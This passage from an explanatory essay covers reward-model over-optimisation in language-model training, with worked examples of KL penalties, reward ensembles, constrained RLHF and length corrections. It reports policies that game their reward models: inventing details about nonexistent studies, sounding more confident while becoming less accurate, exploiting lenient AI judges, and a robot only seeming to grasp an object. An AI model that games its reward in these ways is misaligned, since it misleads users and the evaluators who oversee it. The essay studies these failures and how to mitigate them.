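A confident tone can also mislead automatic judges. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies against two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Policies trained against the Qwen-based model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% to 95% before this training. Policies trained against the Llama-based model invented details less often but left most ordinary factual questions unanswered.

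Wang and colleagues measured a curve that rose and then levelled off. It came from the average of two gold reward models, also built on Qwen and Llama, whose scores correlated at 0.925. Language-model judges from two other families agreed with the gold score on 85% to 87% of pairs, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes. The prompts also rarely contained unanswerable questions, so the curve gives little information about how people would react to the invented details.

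*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a penalty on length made a policy's answers shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The paper proves that scores on a fixed set of test outputs cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another feature. The same reasoning applies to validating a judge, because two judges can agree on every ordinary output but disagree on outputs that only an optimised policy produces.

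Simulated judges can also be consistently lenient. In one example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge gave a piece of software 4 out of 5 and a human expert gave it 2. The paper reports that judges tend to reward tidy code and overlook faults that appear when the program runs. Optimisation can exploit such errors because they consistently go in the same direction.

Human labellers may also choose something that only appears to be what they want, as when people training a simulated robot hand rewarded it for seeming to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on such choices can learn the same mistake, and checking it against more such choices would not reveal the problem.

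### Calibrating a curve with a small human sample

Some calibration is possible before any optimisation. In the method of Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, several people rate each of a few hundred existing outputs, and the proxy scores the same outputs. A calculation then gives gradually more weight to the high-scoring outputs and predicts how the average human rating will change. With d = √KL, as in the earlier laws, the predicted gain is

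A·d + B·d².

A is √2 times the correlation between proxy scores and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings. B measures the first bend in the curve and is negative if the gains start to shrink.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each dataset and tested the predictions on the rest. For human-rated summaries at a KL divergence of 0.10, the average gain was 0.215 rating points and the average prediction error was 0.017. Without B, the error was 0.031.

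However, the largest divergence in the main test was 0.10, and even best-of-2 has a divergence of about 0.19. The over-optimised policies discussed earlier had moved much further. The formula has a peak at d = −A/(2B) when B is negative, but Choi and colleagues warn against using a negative B to predict a later decline. Depending on the dataset, 25% to 53% of the confidence intervals for B included zero, so the calculated peak could be almost anywhere.

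Another option is to tune the judge. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), researchers put human-rated examples from a set of 20 into the judge's prompt. On ten other examples, its agreement score rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Ten examples are too few to confirm the improvement, and tuning on ordinary outputs may not correct errors that appear only after optimisation.

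To calibrate the peak itself, people need to judge outputs from both sides of it. Suppose a judge's curve is a parabola in d with a peak at 3.5 and a curvature of k = 0.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The developer has saved versions of the policy at d = 2 and d = 5, which the judge rates equally because both are h = 1.5 away from its peak. The developer then shows 100 people one pair of answers each, and 77 choose the answer from the version at d = 2. If people's curve is a parabola with the same curvature, their peak is lower than the judge's by

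log(77/23) / (2kh) ≈ 1.0.

The human peak is therefore at about d = 2.5, with a 95% interval from about 2.1 to 2.9. At the judge's peak, the preference loss would be about 0.2, so 55% of people would choose answers from the human peak over those from the judge's peak.

This small sample is enough only because the developer takes the shape of the curve from the judge. If people's curve had half the curvature, the same 77–23 split would put their peak at about 1.5. This is plausible, because a judge more consistent than people tends to produce a more sharply curved scale.

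The developer could avoid relying on the judge's curvature by having people compare each pair of the versions at 2, 3.5 and 5, then fitting a parabola to their choices alone. If the true peak is at 2.5 and the curvature is 0.4, collecting 260 choices for each pair would give an interval from about 1.8 to 2.8. That takes 780 comparisons instead of 7,800, and the judge only decides which versions people see. The developer would have to repeat the comparison after changing the reward model, because the new one could lead the policy to outputs on which the judge makes different errors.

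## What brings a proxy's optimum closer to the preferred point?

Most remedies for over-optimisation either stop the search before it reaches the proxy optimum or change the proxy so that its optimum moves. Stopping early leaves the proxy as wrong as before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, treats optimisation as a budget that developers have to limit.

### Choosing the strength of a KL penalty

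In the earlier example, people like a setting of 6 best and the proxy scores 9 highest. Suppose a policy starts by producing settings that average 2, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The policy that maximises the average proxy score minus λ times the KL divergence then depends on λ as follows:

| Penalty weight λ | Average setting | Average liking |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2.0 | −17.0 |
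| 5 | 4.0 | −4.7 |
| 1.5 | 6.0 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.6 | −2.8 |
| 0.05 | 8.8 | −8.0 |

The proxy optimum is still at 9, but a λ of 1.5 stops the policy at 6. The developer can't tell from the proxy's scores that 1.5 is the right value. If the policy had started at an average of 4, it would have needed a λ of 3 to stop at the same place. If it had started at 7, any optimisation would have made it worse.

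In the gold-model experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a KL penalty worked like stopping training sooner. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The training algorithm also limits how far each update moves the policy from its most recent version. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but the researchers did not know why.

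### Stopping when people's ratings fall

The most direct way to choose a stopping point is to have people rate fresh outputs at intervals during training and to stop when the ratings decline. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes this procedure, which is simple but expensive.

Sampling error makes the first decline an unreliable signal. Suppose 52.5% of people would choose each new version of a policy's answers over the previous version's, and the developer collects 200 choices at each check. The new version will appear worse about 22% of the time. Over four checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63%. It is safer to train past the first apparent decline, save versions along the way and have people compare them afterwards.

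When people choose the stopping point for training, they judge the outputs directly, and human ratings of Reddit summaries show that there can be a real peak in preference. But they can only choose the best version of the policy that training produces. If its outputs became wordier and more accurate at the same time, no stopping point will give the accuracy without the extra words.

### Holding each reward at its useful limit

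Developers often add several rewards together, and each may stop tracking human preference at a different time. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore looked for each reward's "proxy point", the score beyond which increases make the outputs worse.

Researchers trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards. One was METEOR, which measures how closely a reply matches the words of a human reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. To find the proxy points, the researchers trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and plotted an evaluation score against the reward. The evaluation score was an average of other automatic measures of wording and diversity, and no people judged the replies. For both rewards, the score rose and then fell as the reward increased.

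The best pair of scores was different from the two proxy points found separately. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to correlation between the rewards, and an invented example shows how it can happen. Let a and b be the two reward scores, and let the quality of a reply be −(a − 4)² − (b − 4)², which is highest when both are 4. Suppose that training on a alone also raises b, but only half as much. Quality along that path is

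−(a − 4)² − (a/2 − 4)²,

which peaks at a = 4.8, because pushing a too high is worthwhile while b is still catching up. Training on b alone gives 4.8 for b in the same way. A developer who then aimed for 4.8 on both would overshoot. To avoid this, Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards and took its highest point.

They then trained the policy to stay close to its starting point while bringing each reward to its target. The quantity to maximise was

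−KL + μ₁(a − target₁) + μ₂(b − target₂).

The program adjusts the weights μ₁ and μ₂ during training. Each weight rises when its reward is below target and falls when its reward is above target. A weight can become negative, in which case scoring higher on that reward lowers the policy's total reward. An ordinary sum of rewards has fixed weights, so it keeps rewarding higher scores however high they get.

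This method had the best evaluation scores at the end of training, slightly ahead of a version that only required each reward to reach its target. Lowering the targets by 10% led to a lower plateau, and raising them by 10% led to worse replies. Targets from the fitted surface also did better than those found separately. When training ran three times as long, the constrained policy was more stable than one trained on a fixed sum.

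These results come from one small model, two rewards and an automatic evaluation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single learned reward model. It finds the proxy point several times and uses the most conservative one, but it again uses a gold model in place of people. The method also requires knowing where quality peaks before setting a target, so it can't replace that information.

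### Asking several reward models

A developer can instead change the proxy so that it gives lower scores where it is likely to be wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r₅:

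- the mean;
- the worst case, min(r₁, …, r₅);
- the mean minus w times the variance of the five scores, where w is a number that the developer sets.

Suppose all five models score answer A at 2, while four score answer B at 1 and the fifth scores it at 9. B has the higher mean score, 2.6 to 2, so a policy could exploit the fifth model's error. A has the higher worst-case score, 2 to 1. With w = 0.5, the variance penalty reduces B's score to about −2.5 and leaves A's at 2.

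Coste and colleagues optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500, they found no over-optimisation when they used the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models, or the ensemble's mean score minus a variance penalty. Using the mean alone led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

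In reinforcement learning, the two conservative scores reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the decline with almost no loss in performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score.

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. Suppose five models agree on settings from 0 to 5, the range people rated, but beyond 5 their scores change by 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4 per unit. The mean keeps rising, so its optimum is at the end of the available range. The worst-case score starts to fall at 5, only 1 away from the setting people like best. But if the fifth model's score also rose, the worst-case optimum would be at the end of the available range too. Models trained on the same labels can easily share such an error, and so can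 a gold model. Coste and colleagues' main results contain no human ratings of the optimised answers, so they don't show how often this happens.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a single reward model to give low scores to the outputs of a policy optimised against it, while still predicting the original human choices as well as possible. This makes the model less likely to give high scores that the data do not support. But the data do not include people's opinions of the new outputs, so the model may also give low scores to answers that people would have liked.

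### Collecting new labels near the optimum

A developer can collect those opinions by showing people the current policy's outputs, then retrain the reward model on their choices and optimise again. In the example with settings on a line, the proxy predicts that 27% of people would choose 8 over 9, but more than 99% would, because liking is −4 at 8 and −9 at 9. If the developer already knows that liking is a parabola with this curvature, they can use the difference of 5 to place the peak at 6. Otherwise, the retrained model may have its optimum at another setting that nobody has judged, and the developer has to repeat the process.

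It also matters which outputs people compare. A common procedure is to draw N outputs, have someone pick the best and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from such pairs. In the simplest case, where the rejected output is an independent draw and no single output is very probable, their formula reduces to a learned score of

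(N − 1) · log F + constant,

where F is the share of outputs that are worse. The model therefore ranks outputs correctly, but the gaps between scores depend on N. With N = 2, the gap between the 50th and 90th percentiles is 0.59, while the gap between the 90th and 99th is only 0.10. With N = 8, both gaps are seven times as large.

Larger gaps are easier to learn from a few labels. But when N is large, the winners are all near the top, so people rarely compare middling outputs. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating outputs is the bottleneck. They also show that the learned gap between two outputs grows with the share of outputs that fall between them. This suggests that a developer who wants to correct a misplaced optimum should also generate outputs whose quality falls between the current optimum and the answers people seem to prefer.

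Their theory assumes that each output has a fixed hidden value and that the judge always picks the best one. They tested its predictions on synthetic and real preference data. But they studied only the reward model, so we don't know whether people would prefer the policies trained with it. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles still help when developers keep retraining on new human labels.

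New labels can also repeat the raters' own mistakes, as more thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT's users probably would have done in April 2025.

### Features that people like in moderation

Retraining can move a proxy's optimum to the preferred point only if the proxy's formula can peak there. Suppose people like answers of about 150 words. A linear term such as 0.02 × length always rewards a longer answer, so its optimum is the maximum length allowed. Reversing its sign only moves the optimum to the shortest possible answer. If raters see lengths spread evenly on both sides of 150, the best-fitting line is flat, and the developer may wrongly conclude that length doesn't matter.

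A peaked term such as −k(x − c)² has its maximum at c. A KL penalty can stop a policy trained on a linear term, but the stopping point then depends entirely on λ. If the starting lengths have a normal distribution with variance s², a linear term with slope a raises the average length by a·s²/λ, a case of a more general formula that Lamparth and colleagues use. With a starting average of 100 words and a standard deviation of 30, the two kinds of term lead to these lengths:

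| Penalty weight λ | Average length with 0.02x | Average length with −0.002(x − 150)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 139 |
| 0.1 | 280 | 149 |
| 0.01 | 1,900 | 150 |

With the linear term, weakening the penalty makes the answers longer without limit. With the peaked term, it brings them closer to 150.

If other parts of the reward favour length, they move the peak above c. Adding a linear term a·x to −k(x − c)² puts the optimum at c + a/(2k). With a = 0.02, the optimum is 5 words past c if k = 0.002, but 50 words past if k = 0.0002. A developer therefore has to check the optimum of the whole reward, even if c came from a careful study of people's preferences. The best length also varies between requests, so a single c can be wrong for most answers even if it is right on average.

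The slow-beats revision of the interference model is a peaked term of this kind, supported by listeners' ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues similarly penalised the squared distance between each reward score and its target. This method did worse than their adjustable weights in the same automatic evaluation. They note that the developer still has to choose a weight for each squared distance.

### When a correction moves the problem elsewhere

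Developers often try to correct a preference for long answers by subtracting a penalty for each word, which is another linear term. In the length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier, Lamparth and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an openly available reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and trained four policies at each level. The largest penalty had these effects:

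| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias redirects optimisation to another feature. They suggest that shorter answers leave less room to express doubt, and that reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident.

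The cause is a correlation between features, as their linear model shows. Suppose length and confidence are measured in standard deviations, each has a weight of 1 in the reward, their correlation in the starting policy's answers is −0.5, and λ is 1. Optimisation raises each by 0.5, because raising one tends to lower the other. If the developer removes length from the reward, average length falls to 0.5 below its starting value and average confidence rises to 1 above. The increase in confidence doubles, although its weight in the reward is the same.

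A reward model can appear to be corrected for length bias overall but still be biased among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that removes the overall trend between reward and length. It reduced the average size of the correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter answers, and three of these had a stronger length bias than before. When the researchers used the corrected models to select answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one of them.

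One proposal is to test a correction on the outputs that optimisation produces. The developer runs best-of-n or a short period of reinforcement learning, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one. The developer then checks whether true reward has improved and whether other features, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy, have shifted. The proposal includes repeating the test with two unrelated starting policies, because the same correction can help one and harm another.

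None of the 30 published corrections surveyed came with all of this evidence. With five, true reward fell in at least one setting. Twelve showed an improvement on optimised outputs, but too little was reported about other features. For the remaining thirteen, true reward was not measured on optimised outputs.

The proposed test can detect a shift only in features that someone has thought to measure. It also assumes that the developer can measure true reward. The length experiment used factual accuracy as the true reward and no people rated the answers, so the results don't show whether people liked the short, confident answers less. To test for preference, people would need to compare the two optimised policies.

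### Searching without a proxy

People can also remove the proxy and its errors by searching for the preferred point themselves, judging every step. This has worked for problems with a few adjustable features, such as the four exoskeleton timings and the three-note chords described earlier.

Finding the preferred point gets harder as the number of features grows. Even if liking is a parabola, describing it takes one slope for each feature and one curvature for each feature and each pair of features. That is 2 numbers for one feature, 14 for four, 27 for six and 5,150 for a hundred. A search can find a good setting without estimating all of these numbers, but changing one feature at a time is slow if the features interact.

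A language model also has to answer requests that nobody has seen before, so people can't find the best answers in advance the way they can find a pleasant chord once and use it many times. Developers accept a reward model's errors because it can score answers to new requests.

People can combine the two approaches by searching only the few numbers that control the optimisation, such as λ, n or the targets for each reward. Moskovitz and colleagues automated such a search. During a single training run, their program repeatedly adjusted the two targets, trained the policy to reach them and checked the evaluation score. It achieved strong scores with much less total training than a search using separate runs, although it sometimes settled on a pair of targets that was better than nearby pairs but not the best overall.

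One suggestion is to pause training occasionally and ask human evaluators which outputs they prefer, then use their answers to adjust the proxy's targets. If this search took 20 steps and each step needed 780 comparisons at $0.30 each, the ratings would cost about $4,700. Smaller samples would cost less, but the search would move the targets in the wrong direction more often.
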